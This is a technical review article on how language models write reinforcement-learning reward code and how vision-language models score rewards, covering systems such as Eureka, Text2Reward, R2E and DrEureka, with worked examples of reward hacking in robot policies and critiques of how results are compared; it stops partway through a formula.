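# Reward functions written by language models and rewards scored by vision-language models

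## Rewards in reinforcement learning and the three ways a model can supply them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Researchers have used the method to play backgammon and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to train language models. Most tasks do not come with a reward, so engineers have usually written one by hand, largely by trial and error. In the last few years, researchers have tried using pretrained models instead. Language models can write the reward as computer code, or judge a written account of what an agent did. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take both images and text as input, can judge whether a picture shows a finished task.

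### Turning a cube in the hand

In one simulated robot task, a five-fingered hand called the Shadow Hand holds a cube and has to turn it to a target orientation. At each short time step, the agent receives an observation and outputs an action. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write rewards for this task and many others. In its version, the observation is a list of 211 numbers describing the situation, and the action is a list of 20 numbers that move the hand. The policy is the trained mapping from observations to actions, in practice a neural network. An episode is one attempt, from a starting position to a time limit. Training runs a great many episodes and adjusts the network slightly towards actions that led to more reward.

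"More reward" means more in total over the episode, with a discount. *MLREF* (2026), a recent work on reward design with language models, gives the usual formula for the quantity that a policy $\pi$ should maximise under a reward function $R$:

$$J(\pi; R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The reward function $R$ gives the reward at each step, and the policy learns what the designer wants only from these rewards. If $R$ omits the requirement that the cube stay in the hand, nothing else in training will supply that requirement.

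### Sparse and shaped rewards

The most obvious reward for the cube is a sparse one, which distinguishes only success from failure. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning for in-hand robotic manipulation using Davenport chained rotations* (2022) describes the version in OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of test environments: the agent gets 0 at each step where the cube is within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the target, and −1 at every other step. This reward specifies the task well but at first gives the policy almost nothing to learn from. An untrained policy moves the fingers more or less at random, and a cube in a uniformly random orientation lies within 0.1 radians of a given target about once in 19,000 draws.[^1] Nearly every early episode therefore yields only −1s, and a policy that turned the cube most of the way gets the same score as one that dropped it. The learning algorithm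 works by comparing better outcomes with worse ones, so it has nothing to compare. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) describes the same problem in statistical terms: when the task reward is sparse or arrives many steps late, estimates of it are noisy and the learning signal is weak.

The standard remedy is a shaped reward, which adds terms that reward progress toward the goal. *Learning a Shape-Conditioned Agent for Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation of Various Objects* (2024) uses one for almost the same task. If $\theta_t$ is the angle between the object and its target at step $t$, the main term is $\theta_{t-1} - \theta_t$, the amount by which the angle has shrunk since the last step. A cap of 0.1 radians per step keeps the policy from spinning the object too fast, and other terms penalize letting the object drift or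 the joints stray from their starting positions. A twitch that turns the object one degree the right way receives slightly more reward than a twitch the wrong way, so training has a signal to learn from starting with the first episode.

It is easy to write a version of this that goes wrong. Suppose the designer pays for every reduction in the angle and forgets to charge for increases. A policy that turns the cube to the target and holds it there can earn at most $\pi$, about 3.14, because no orientation is further than that from the target. A policy that rocks the cube 0.1 radians forwards and then 0.1 radians back earns 0.1 every second step, which comes to 15 over an episode of 300 steps, and it need never reach the target at all. The published formula avoids this loop, since there the backward half of each rock costs at least as much as the forward half earned. (Potential-based shaping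 turns this kind of bookkeeping into a general guarantee.)

Reward hacking means obtaining high reward without doing what the designer intended. Lee and colleagues describe it as an algorithm finding unintended strategies that maximise the added reward and fail at the original task. It can be harder to notice during training than an ordinary failure to learn. A policy that never learned to move the cube has low reward and few successes, so the engineer can see that something is wrong. The rocking policy also has few successes, but its reward is excellent, so a plot of reward alone would suggest that training had worked. A separate, milder problem occurs when a policy does the task but the added reward limits how well it does it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that should walk fast. A reward for moving like a human may keep it from discovering faster gaits that do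 not look human.

Engineers commonly deal with both problems by adding the sparse task reward to the shaped reward and tuning the weight between them, which is tedious. Lee and colleagues automate the tuning. They train two policies side by side, one on the shaped reward alone and one on the mixture, and raise the weight on the task reward whenever the second policy does worse at the task than the first. When non-experts wrote rewards for simulated robot tasks, ordinary training on those rewards often failed, but the researchers report that their method could still reach expert-level performance. This is decent evidence that writing a shaped reward takes skill. It also shows how useful a separate measure of the task is, since the method depends on having one during training.

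### The reward design problem

Ma and colleagues state the search for a good reward as a formal problem, which they adapt from work by Singh, Lewis and Barto. It has four parts:

- $M$, the world model: the possible states, the possible actions, and the rule by which actions change states. For the cube this is the physics simulator with the hand in it.
- $\mathcal{R}$, the space of reward functions under consideration.
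- $A$, a learning algorithm. It takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy, $A(R)$, trained to maximise it.
- $F$, the task metric, which papers also call the fitness function. It takes a policy and returns one score.

The aim is to find the reward function whose trained policy scores highest:

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} F(A(R))$$

The designer can only query $F$ by training a policy, running it and reading off the score. When a language model is the designer, $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of programs, and the model also gets a sentence that states the task. For the cube, the sentence is "To make the shadow hand spin the object to a target orientation", and $F$ is the number of consecutive successes, each within 0.1 radians of the target. An inner loop trains a policy on one fixed reward, and an outer loop compares the trained policies to search for a better reward.

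Training uses $R$ at every step, while $F$ is used to evaluate the resulting policy. Rewards from different reward functions can't be compared directly. For example, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes its total reward ten times larger. So an engineer with two candidate reward functions has to compare the resulting policies by their scores under $F$, not by how much reward each collected.

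$F$ is a poor reward for the cube because it gives the sparse signal described above. But the best reward can differ from $F$ even in a toy world, as *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) showed by testing 3,240 reward functions. The agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. $F$ went up by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Water added nothing to $F$, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry alone, so it penalized thirst, which $F$ ignores. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on hunger also penalized thirst. The extra penalty for thirst helped only within a narrow range around 0.04, where results peaked.

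*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, shows that rewarding a useful step can also distract the agent from the goal. The food was in two closed boxes, the agent had to open a box and eat at the very next step, and $F$ counted meals. Out of 54,000 reward functions, the best ones rewarded opening boxes as well as eating, which taught the agent a useful habit. Some others led the agent to keep both boxes open even more of the time but neglect to eat. This looks like very small-scale reward hacking, and the researchers could detect it only because they counted meals separately from the reward.

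(The two formulations differ in one detail. In the 2009 framework $F$ scores everything the agent does over its lifetime, including its blunders while learning. Ma and colleagues score policies that training has produced.)

$F$ can also miss part of what people want. The cube's $F$ counts successes and contains no term for how hard the fingers squeeze. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their task metric may not fully match human intent, and that many open-ended tasks have no such metric. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which is about a car-racing game, assumes that the search has no access to $F$, because success can be too vague or too complex to define as a number. In such cases writing $F$ is about as hard as writing $R$, so the formal problem only moves the difficulty from $R$ to $F$.

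### Code, images and text

*Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes language models that output reward values directly from those that write executable code to compute them. When the input can include images as well as text, there are three sources of reward.

| Source of reward | What goes in | What comes out | How often the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
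| Code written by a language model | A task description, usually with the simulator's source code or a list of its variables | A program that computes the reward at every step | Once per reward function |
| Scores from a VLM | A camera frame or short clip, and a sentence describing the goal | A number, or a yes or no | Once per frame or clip |
| Judgments by a language model on text | A written account of an event, or of how an episode ended | A verdict that a small program converts to a number | Once per event |

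For the cube, reward code is the natural choice as long as the hand is simulated. The language model writes the code before training starts, and an ordinary program then computes the reward at each step with little compute. But the program needs the cube's exact orientation as a variable, which a simulator provides and a camera filming a real hand doesn't, unless somebody builds a tracking system. A VLM needs only the picture, but it has to run throughout training and distinguish an almost-right orientation from a right one by sight. Scoring from text suits the cube badly because somebody would first have to put the rotation into words. It suits games and negotiations much better because their events often come as text already.

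One of the earliest examples comes from negotiation. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 as the reward function itself. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), a review of the field, calls this the first study to use large language models for reward design. The prompt had four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective (a few examples or a short description), a text version of the episode, and a question asking whether the outcome met the objective. A hand-written parser turned GPT-3's reply into a reward of 0 or 1, which was used to train the agent.

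Their clearest experiment used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the split, both get nothing. The agent played the second player for a user with a particular preference, such as rejecting anything below 30%. Given ten labelled examples, GPT-3 and an ordinary supervised model labelled new proposals about equally well. Given one example with a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate, while the supervised model, which could use only the example, got worse. Without the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy dropped by 31.67% on average, so most of the benefit came from the explanation. The researchers also tested simple two-player matrix games, with objectives such as equal payoffs, and a longer negotiation task in which the user wanted a certain bargaining style. Across the three tasks,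 they report that their agents matched the user's objective more accurately than the baselines, by an average of 35%. In a pilot with ten people, users also rated an agent trained for their own objective as better aligned than one trained for a different objective.

Kwon and colleagues kept $R$ and $F$ separate. For most experiments they wrote down each imagined user's true preferences as a function. They used it to grade the agents trained on GPT-3's verdicts, but never as those agents' reward, and they trained separate agents on it as a benchmark. In the Ultimatum Game the agents trained on GPT-3's verdicts were about as accurate as GPT-3's labels, which is reassuring, but the setting gave them little chance to exploit GPT-3's mistakes. The Ultimatum Game and the matrix games last a single step, and to save money the researchers queried GPT-3 in batches and stored its answers, covering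 50 proposals in the Ultimatum Game and a handful of outcomes in each matrix game. An agent that trains on a short stored list of verdicts can learn the mistakes on the list but cannot find new ones. The negotiation task gave agents more room to find new mistakes, and a robot hand that produces a new camera image at every step gives far more.

[^1]: For a uniformly random rotation, the probability of an angle below $\theta$ is $(\theta - \sin\theta)/\pi$, or about 0.00005 at $\theta = 0.1$. The rotations of a real cube in a hand are not uniformly random, so this figure only indicates the order of magnitude.

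## How a language model writes and revises reward code

In 2023 several groups had language models write reward code for robots. The groups differed in how much of the program they let the model write and what they told it about failed drafts. Most later systems keep the same loop of writing and revising, but change how they allocate training runs or what they carry over from one round to the next.

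### Filling in a template

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, let GPT-4 write very little. The researchers wrote a fixed set of reward terms by hand for each robot, and the model chose which terms to use and which numbers to put in them. The reward always had the same form:

$$R(s, a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s, a, \psi_i)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ measures an error, such as the height of the robot's torso minus a target height $\psi_i$, and equals zero when the robot is exactly on target. The function $n_i$ turns the error into a penalty, and $w_i$ is a weight.

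The model first fills in a plain-English form with blanks for quantities such as the torso's height and tilt. The prompt supplies facts that the model would otherwise have to guess, such as that a four-legged robot's torso is about 0.3 m high when the robot stands normally and 0.65 m when it stands upright on two feet. A second prompt then instructs the model to turn the completed form into function calls that set the parameters, without inventing any functions.

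Without the form, a model writing a reward for opening a drawer often rewarded only the drawer's movement and left out moving the hand to the handle. The form for that robot begins with where the palm should go, which makes this step hard to omit.

The system built by Yu and colleagues uses model predictive control instead of training a policy. At each moment, a planner simulates possible sequences of actions, starts on the one with the highest total reward, and plans again. A user can therefore see the effect of a new reward at once and ask for a correction. In one demonstration, four successive instructions got a simulated quadruped to stand up and moonwalk. Yu and colleagues report that the method reliably handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the language model combined ready-made movement skills.

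However, somebody has to write the form and the reward terms for every new type of robot, and the terms can't change as a task moves from one stage to the next. The researchers name reliable reward design from scratch as the next goal.

### Writing free-form code

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) dropped the template and let GPT-4 write any Python code. GPT-4 received an instruction such as "push the chair to the marked position", a compact description of the environment written as Python classes, and a list of useful functions. It could use if-else conditions to reward different things at different stages, such as approaching a cube, then grasping it, then lifting it.

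The researchers also adapted the template method to reinforcement learning as a baseline. It worked well on only two of the simulated manipulation tasks in ManiSkill2. One reason was that the template treated each object as a single point, which poorly describes objects such as office chairs.

Some prompts also included a worked example. A program searched a library of instructions and their tested reward code for the instruction closest to the new one, excluding the expert's code for the task itself. The example mostly helped by showing GPT-4 how to divide a reward into stages. Without one, GPT-4 tended to add the rewards for all the stages together, which trained worse policies. But a badly matched example could hurt. For a door-opening task, the code GPT-4 wrote with an example left out the change in the door's position, and learning suffered.

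Before training, Xie and colleagues ran the code and returned any error message to the model until the code ran without errors. This cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. After training, a person watched a video of the policy and wrote a comment, which went into the next prompt. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the model had a worked example for its first draft. Drafts written without one improved less.

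Even without human comments, the generated rewards did about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. The researchers tuned the training settings to suit the expert rewards, which if anything biased the comparison against the generated code. Simulated legged robots performed six new movements, such as a backflip, successfully in 94% to 100% of attempts, although the researchers judged success themselves from videos.

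Training one policy took between half an hour and ten hours, and a person had to watch the result before the next revision, so the process was practical for two or three rounds but not for hundreds of drafts.

### The Eureka loop

Eureka, the system that Ma and colleagues built, replaces the person with the task metric $F$ and an automatic summary of training. One run works as follows:

1. A script extracts the parts of the simulator's source code that define the state and action variables, and leaves out any existing reward code. The prompt combines this extract with the description of the task.
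2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, each an independent sample from the same prompt.
3. For each function that runs, PPO trains a separate policy. (PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.) The program scores each policy with $F$.
4. The program picks the function whose policy scored highest in this batch. If the score also beats every earlier score in the run, the program saves that function as the best so far.
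5. The batch's winner goes into the next prompt together with its reward reflection, a text summary of how training went. The loop then returns to step 2.

Each run ends after five iterations and outputs the saved function. Because the search can get stuck near a mediocre reward, the researchers do five independent runs per task. This produces up to 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 candidate reward functions per task, and nearly as many trained policies if most of the code executes.

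At the training speeds that Xie and colleagues reported, training 400 policies would take between 200 and 4,000 machine-hours. Ma and colleagues could run the search because they used Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on graphics processors and makes policy learning up to a thousand times faster.

Apart from the source code and the task description, the prompt contains only generic advice. The reward function may use only variables that exist in the environment. It should return each of its terms separately as well as the total, which makes the later summary possible. It may also pass terms through an exponential to keep them within a fixed range. Each term transformed this way needs its own named "temperature", a number that controls how sharply the reward falls off. GPT-4 has to infer the rest from variable names such as `fingertip_pos` and `goal_rot`.

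### Why 16 candidates

Generated reward code often fails to run. It may refer to a variable that doesn't exist or combine arrays of incompatible shapes. Eureka's code can also fail because it must compile under TorchScript, a restricted form of Python.

Xie and colleagues handled failing code by repairing it, while Eureka samples more programs. If each of 16 samples fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all 16 fail with probability $p^{16}$. For $p = 0.5$ this is about 1 in 65,000, and even for $p = 0.8$ it is under 3%. Ma and colleagues found at least one working program among the 16 samples in the first iteration in every environment they tried.

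The argument depends on $p$ being well below 1. If the source code extract omits a variable that the task needs, most samples may fail for the same reason, and at $p = 0.99$ all 16 samples in a batch still fail 85% of the time. Drawing 16 samples also gives the search some choice among the programs that run, which is useful because a program can run and still train a useless policy.

### Reward reflection and the three kinds of edit

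A score under $F$ measures how well a reward worked but does not show which part of it to change. The reward reflection therefore lists the value of every reward term, along with $F$, at regular points during training. The list also shows which of these values improved under the algorithm being used, which matters because the same reward can work well with one algorithm and badly with another.

The prompt includes instructions for interpreting the list. If the success rate stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole function. If one term barely changes, training has not been able to improve it, so the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one term is much larger than the rest, the model should shrink it.

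Ma and colleagues distinguish three kinds of edit: changing a coefficient, changing the functional form of a term, and adding a new term. Here is an invented revision of a reward for turning a cube in the hand that uses all of them:

```python
# Before
rotation = exp(-20 * angle)
distance = -0.5 * dist_from_palm
reward = rotation + distance

# After
rotation = exp(-2 * angle)                        # new coefficient
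distance = -1.0 if dist_from_palm > 0.1 else 0.0  # new functional form
bonus = 5.0 if angle < 0.1 else 0.0               # new term
reward = rotation + distance + bonus
```

Suppose the reflection for the first version gives these averages at four points in training:

| | Start | One third | Two thirds | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rotation` | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| `distance` | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
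| Consecutive successes ($F$) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The rotation term is flat because its coefficient is too large. When the cube is 1 radian from the target, $e^{-20}$ is about two billionths, and turning the cube 0.1 radians closer raises the reward by practically nothing. The policy could improve only the distance term, so it learned to hold the cube against the palm. With a coefficient of 2, the same small turn raises the reward from 0.135 to 0.165. The new distance term lets the hand lift the cube while turning it. It penalizes the policy only when the cube is more than 10 cm away, which usually means that the hand has dropped it. The bonus rewards the policy for reaching the target.

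Real revisions can fix one error and introduce another. In an example that Ma and colleagues print for the same kind of task, the first draft added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, which rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away. A later edit replaced this term with an exponential that rewards closeness. Another edit added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. As printed, though, that penalty is 0.2 just above a speed of 0.5 radians per second and only about 0.016 at 1 radian per second, so above the limit, the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster.

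Eureka's loop tests whether the trained policy scores well under $F$, not whether each term does what its name suggests. A policy can score well despite a faulty term. The reflection still helps the search, since scores fell when the researchers removed it and gave the model only $F$.

### Spending fewer training runs

Training policies takes nearly all the compute in this loop, so rejecting bad candidates earlier can make it more efficient. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) presents CARD, a system in which a Coder writes reward functions and an Evaluator returns feedback on them. The Evaluator can assess a new function through trajectory preference evaluation, which does not require a training run at every iteration.

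For the cube, a check of this kind could run the new reward code on two recorded attempts, one that succeeded and one that dropped the cube, and return the code for revision if the failure scored higher. This takes very little compute, but it tests the code only on behaviour already recorded. The cube reward that does not penalize increases in the angle could easily score a successful turn above a drop and pass the check, and the rocking policy would appear only once training had begun.

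ORSO, another method from 2024, instead divides the training budget among the candidates. It trains with one candidate for a short stretch, then uses the task metric to choose the next, so a poor reward uses little computing time. Dividing the budget this way could neglect a reward that produces slow progress at first but good results later, so any such method has to reserve some of the budget for candidates that are behind.

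### Keeping what worked

Eureka outputs the best reward it has found, but each new prompt starts from the winner of the latest batch, even when an earlier batch produced something better. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise this in *R2E* because the samples are random, so one bad batch can pull the search away from a good reward. They also object that all 16 candidates come from the same prompt, so any variety among them is largely due to chance.

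RF-Agent (Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the memory problem with Monte Carlo tree search. As *MLREF* describes it, the search keeps a tree of reward functions, picks a promising one to revise, trains a policy on the revision and passes the score back up the tree. It can therefore return to an older reward function when recent revisions score poorly.

R* (Li and colleagues, 2025) separates the structure of a reward from its numbers. *MLREF* summarises the method as crossover on abstract syntax trees (swapping parts between two programs according to their grammatical structure) combined with parameter tuning based on preferences. The cube example shows why the separation is useful. Its rotation term had a sensible structure but a bad coefficient, and a search that evaluates only whole programs might discard the structure along with the coefficient.

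*MLREF* keeps a shared pool of reward terms, which it calls modules. Each module has a name, a description and a piece of code, and a reward is a weighted sum of modules from the pool. In each iteration, the language model proposes three variants of the pool by adding, deleting, modifying or rewriting modules, and the program trains a policy for each variant. The program then discards variants that score too far below the best result so far and merges the modules of the others. If it discards every variant, it goes back to the previous pool.

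The weights come partly from the language model's judgment and partly from training data. The program correlates each module's reward with the policy's performance, allowing for a delay between the two. Modules with a higher correlation get more weight, and a bonus for rarely used modules keeps the search from converging too early.

Correlation may be a poor measure of what a term contributes. A penalty on energy use, for example, grows as a robot learns to run faster, so it correlates negatively with performance even if it keeps the robot's gait stable. The language model's share of the weight may correct for this, but the formula does not directly measure what would happen without the term.

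*MLREF* reports average performance 25.2% above the best competing method on the tasks it labels locomotion and 6.6% above on manipulation tasks. Its method came first on four of the seven locomotion tasks and only two of the ten manipulation tasks. In tests on only three tasks, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o lowered performance more than removing the module pool did, to 41% of the full system's compared with 73%.

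In R2E, the language model still works with whole reward functions, but it takes on three roles, each with its own prompt. The Explorer looks for unusual rewards, the Guardian makes cautious repairs to the current best one, and the Evolver combines two good ones. All three draw on an "elite pool" of the five best rewards so far. The first batch is written without roles. After that, each iteration has 16 candidates. The Explorer initially writes 12 and the other two roles write two each, but this later shifts to none for the Explorer and eight for each of the others.

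The roles seem to produce different kinds of candidates. On a task with a four-fingered robot hand, the Explorer's rewards scored 4.9 on average and varied widely, while the Guardian's averaged 18.8 and varied little. When the pool held 16 rewards instead of five, the score on a task of making a four-legged robot run fell from 7.26 to 3.84, presumably because the roles built on weaker examples more often.

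Chang and colleagues also varied the number of iterations and the number of candidates in each. Extra rounds of feedback seemed to help more than larger batches. Five rounds of eight candidates beat three rounds of 16 on all three tasks tested, with fewer candidates in total. On a task in which two hands pull the cap off a pen, the success rate was 75% with five rounds and 65% with three. On another task, the difference was too small to mean much.

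(The same approach has spread beyond robots. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *READY*, use it to write rewards for policies that tune optimisation algorithms. One of their prompts includes a record of recent generations, so the language model can see which changes came before an improvement.)

It is hard to say which of these systems is best. In the R2E paper's own comparison, R2E scored highest on all six Isaac Gym tasks, averaging 2.49 against 2.15 for RF-Agent and 1.46 for Eureka. On this scale, the sparse reward scores 0 and the human-written reward scores 1. But about three quarters of R2E's lead over RF-Agent comes from one task, opening a cabinet. The human-written reward does so badly on that task that a 100% success rate scores about 8, and RF-Agent's 82% scores 6.6.

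The scores of older methods used as baselines also change from paper to paper. On the Shadow Hand cube task, Eureka scored 17.1 and RF-Agent 16.5 in the *MLREF* comparison, while in the R2E comparison Eureka scored 4.9 and RF-Agent 8.0. The two papers used different language models, and both limited each method to about 80 candidates, a fifth of what Ma and colleagues originally allowed Eureka. The differences are so large that results can't be compared across papers, and even whether Eureka or RF-Agent ranks higher depends on who ran the test.

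## Measured gains on dexterous and other robot tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka in 2023 on 29 simulated tasks with 10 different robot bodies. Nine tasks came with the Isaac Gym simulator, including making a humanoid run, a quadcopter hover, an arm open a cabinet and a Shadow Hand turn a cube. The other 20 came from a benchmark in which two Shadow Hands work together, for example to throw and catch an object, pull the cap off a pen or pour from a kettle.

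Each task already had a task metric $F$ and a shaped reward written by the researchers who designed the task. Ma and colleagues trained policies on the human reward, on $F$ as a sparse reward, and on Eureka's final reward. They report that Eureka outperformed the human reward on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the reported 83% seems to include ties.

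They also adapted the template method of Yu and colleagues as a baseline, building its reward terms from parts of the human rewards where possible. The baseline performed comparably on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, but fell far behind on tasks with many variables. Its reward for the humanoid set only a torso height, a speed and a heading, and the resulting policy did no better than one trained on the sparse reward.

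### What the normalised score measures

Isaac Gym tasks have metrics in different units, such as distance, speed and number of successes. To put them on one scale, Ma and colleagues use the human-normalised score, on which the sparse reward gets 0 and the human one normally gets 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Method} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

Each word stands for the value of $F$ reached by policies trained on that reward. The absolute value keeps the sign correct when the human reward does worse than the sparse reward.

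The score becomes very large when the human reward barely beats the sparse one. Here are three invented tasks measured by success rate:

| | Sparse | Human | Generated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0% | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Task B | 0% | 5% | 15% | 3.0 |
| Task C | 4% | 5% | 15% | 11.0 |

The generated reward beats the human one by 10 percentage points in every row. The scores differ by a factor of ten because the denominator shrinks from 80 points to 1.

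Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before computing the 52% average, to keep a single task from dominating it. The average still doesn't describe a typical task. For example, an average of 1.52 would result if eight tasks reached the cap, 16 exactly matched the human reward and five scored about 0.8. The 52% also doesn't mean that success rates rose by 52%.

The raw success rates on the two-handed tasks avoid the problem, and Eureka led on those too, with the highest mean, median and interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the runs).

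### Whether the comparison with experts is fair

Eureka's reward is the best of up to 400 candidates, while the human reward is a single candidate. The human rewards presumably went through some trial and error too, but probably much less. If GPT-4's rewards and the experts' rewards had the same distribution of quality, the best of the 80 rewards generated in one Eureka run would still beat a single expert reward about 80 times out of 81.

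Winning on 83% of tasks supports the claim that the whole search usually finds a reward at least as good as the one the experts published. The results also suggest that, draft for draft, GPT-4 writes worse rewards than an expert, since even the best rewards from the first iteration did worse than the human ones on average. For an engineer with a fast simulator and a task metric, the result of the whole search may be more useful to know.

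The scoring may also favour Eureka slightly. For every method, the researchers scored each training run by the highest value of $F$ among 10 saved checkpoints, which helps rewards whose training curves fluctuate. A policy that swings between 50% and 90% success gets 90%, more than one that holds steady at 80%. Ma and colleagues note that Eureka's curves were on average less smooth than those of the human rewards.

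The researchers suspect that the PPO settings caused this. The settings came with the benchmarks and had been tuned to make the human-written rewards work well. The researchers left them unchanged, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. They also trained five new policies on each final reward, so one lucky training run during the search could not produce the reported score. However, those five runs measure only the noise in training, not how much the result would change if someone repeated the search, and the main results use the best of five searches.

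Engineers often already have a reward and want a better one. Ma and colleagues tested this case on several two-handed tasks by giving Eureka the human reward as its first draft. The resulting rewards beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on every task, even where the human reward was poor. Their explanation is that designers usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. This seems plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from the simpler explanation that a search benefits from a better starting point.

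### What the feedback contributes

Removing reward reflection cut the average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks by 28.6%. The loss was larger on tasks with more variables, where it is harder to guess which reward term is causing the problem. Generating 32 reward functions in a single iteration produced lower scores than two iterations of 16 on both benchmarks, so the feedback helped more than extra first drafts did. Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered the scores, but most Isaac Gym tasks stayed at or above human level.

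Ma and colleagues also report that the rewards improved steadily over the five iterations, but they plotted the best reward found so far, which can hardly go down. *MLREF* reran Eureka in 2026 on 17 of these tasks with a newer language model, and plotted the best reward of each batch instead. By this measure, Eureka's results improved early and then levelled off. On a task in which two hands side by side pass an object between them, they dropped sharply after a strong first iteration.

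The rerun of Eureka in *MLREF* gives some support to the original comparison with experts. Eureka averaged a normalised score of 2.1 over seven Isaac Gym tasks, where 1 is the human level. The rerun is not a full replication, because *MLREF* took the human and sparse scores from *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and did not cap the scores as Ma and colleagues did.

The same generated reward can also produce very different results from one training run to the next. On the task of lifting a pot with two hands, Eureka's final reward had an average success rate of 57% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Since success rates range from 0 to 100%, a spread that wide means that some runs almost always succeeded and others almost always failed, with identical reward code.

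### Pen spinning

As a harder test, Ma and colleagues had a simulated Shadow Hand spin a pen through a fixed pattern as many times as possible. They adapted the existing cube task by replacing the cube with a pen and left the physics unchanged.

The researchers trained the policy in two stages, an approach called curriculum learning. In the first stage, the hand learned to turn the pen to random target orientations, using a reward that Eureka had written for that task. In the second, they replaced the random targets with a fixed sequence of waypoints that trace out the spin. Each time the pen reached a waypoint, the next one became the target, and the sequence restarted after the last. The reward stayed the same because it only compares the pen with its current target.

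Neither the policy from the first stage nor a policy trained on the waypoints from scratch could complete a single cycle of the pattern. The policy trained in both stages spun the pen for many cycles in a row.

Ma and colleagues describe this as the first rapid pen spinning by a simulated five-fingered hand, an impressive result for 2023. However, all three policies used Eureka's reward, so the comparison shows the value of the human-designed curriculum. Measuring the generated reward's contribution would require training with a hand-written reward through the same two stages.

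A later system used a different method to spin pens with a physical hand. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, it learned first from simulated examples and then from fewer than 50 real ones, and could spin more than ten pen-like objects.

### From simulation to a real robot

A reward that works in a simulator can train a policy that fails on hardware. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, explain why searching in simulation can make this worse. A policy can often raise its simulated score by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally, so the search tends to favour rewards without safety terms. Their method changes Eureka in three steps:

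1. GPT-4 writes and revises the reward as before, but the task description now includes a safety instruction. For the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, the prompt asks for a speed of 2 m/s. It also asks for a level torso about 0.34 m high and smooth leg movements that stay away from the joint limits.
2. A program tests the trained policy in simulators with altered physics. It changes one parameter at a time, such as friction or added mass, and records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds.
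3. GPT-4 receives these ranges and decides which parameters to vary and by how much. The researchers then train a new policy while the physics varies within the chosen limits, so that it learns to cope with conditions the simulator gets wrong. This technique is called domain randomisation.

GPT-4 proposed 16 sets of limits, and the researchers trained one policy with each. The policies' simulated scores weren't comparable because each policy had trained under different physics, so the researchers tested all 16 on the real robot.

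The Go1 had to run along a 5-metre track. These are the averages for the main combinations of reward and randomisation:

| Reward | Randomisation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Human-designed | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | Human-designed | 1.35 | 4.83 |
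| GPT-4, with safety instruction | GPT-4, without the tested ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | GPT-4, with the tested ranges | 1.66 | 4.64 |

The second and third rows show the effect of leaving out the safety instruction. Neither policy had domain randomisation. On the real robot, the policy trained with the instruction ran at 1.21 m/s, while the one trained without it could not walk.

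The reward code suggests a reason. Without the instruction, GPT-4 wrote a sum of three terms: a reward for being close to the target speed, and penalties for abrupt changes in action and for rotation of the body. The torso's height, its tilt and the joint limits did not appear. With the instruction, GPT-4 wrote a product of five factors, none of which can exceed 1:

$$R = e^{-|v - 2|} \cdot e^{-5|h - 0.34|} \cdot e^{-5d} \cdot L \cdot e^{-0.1c}$$

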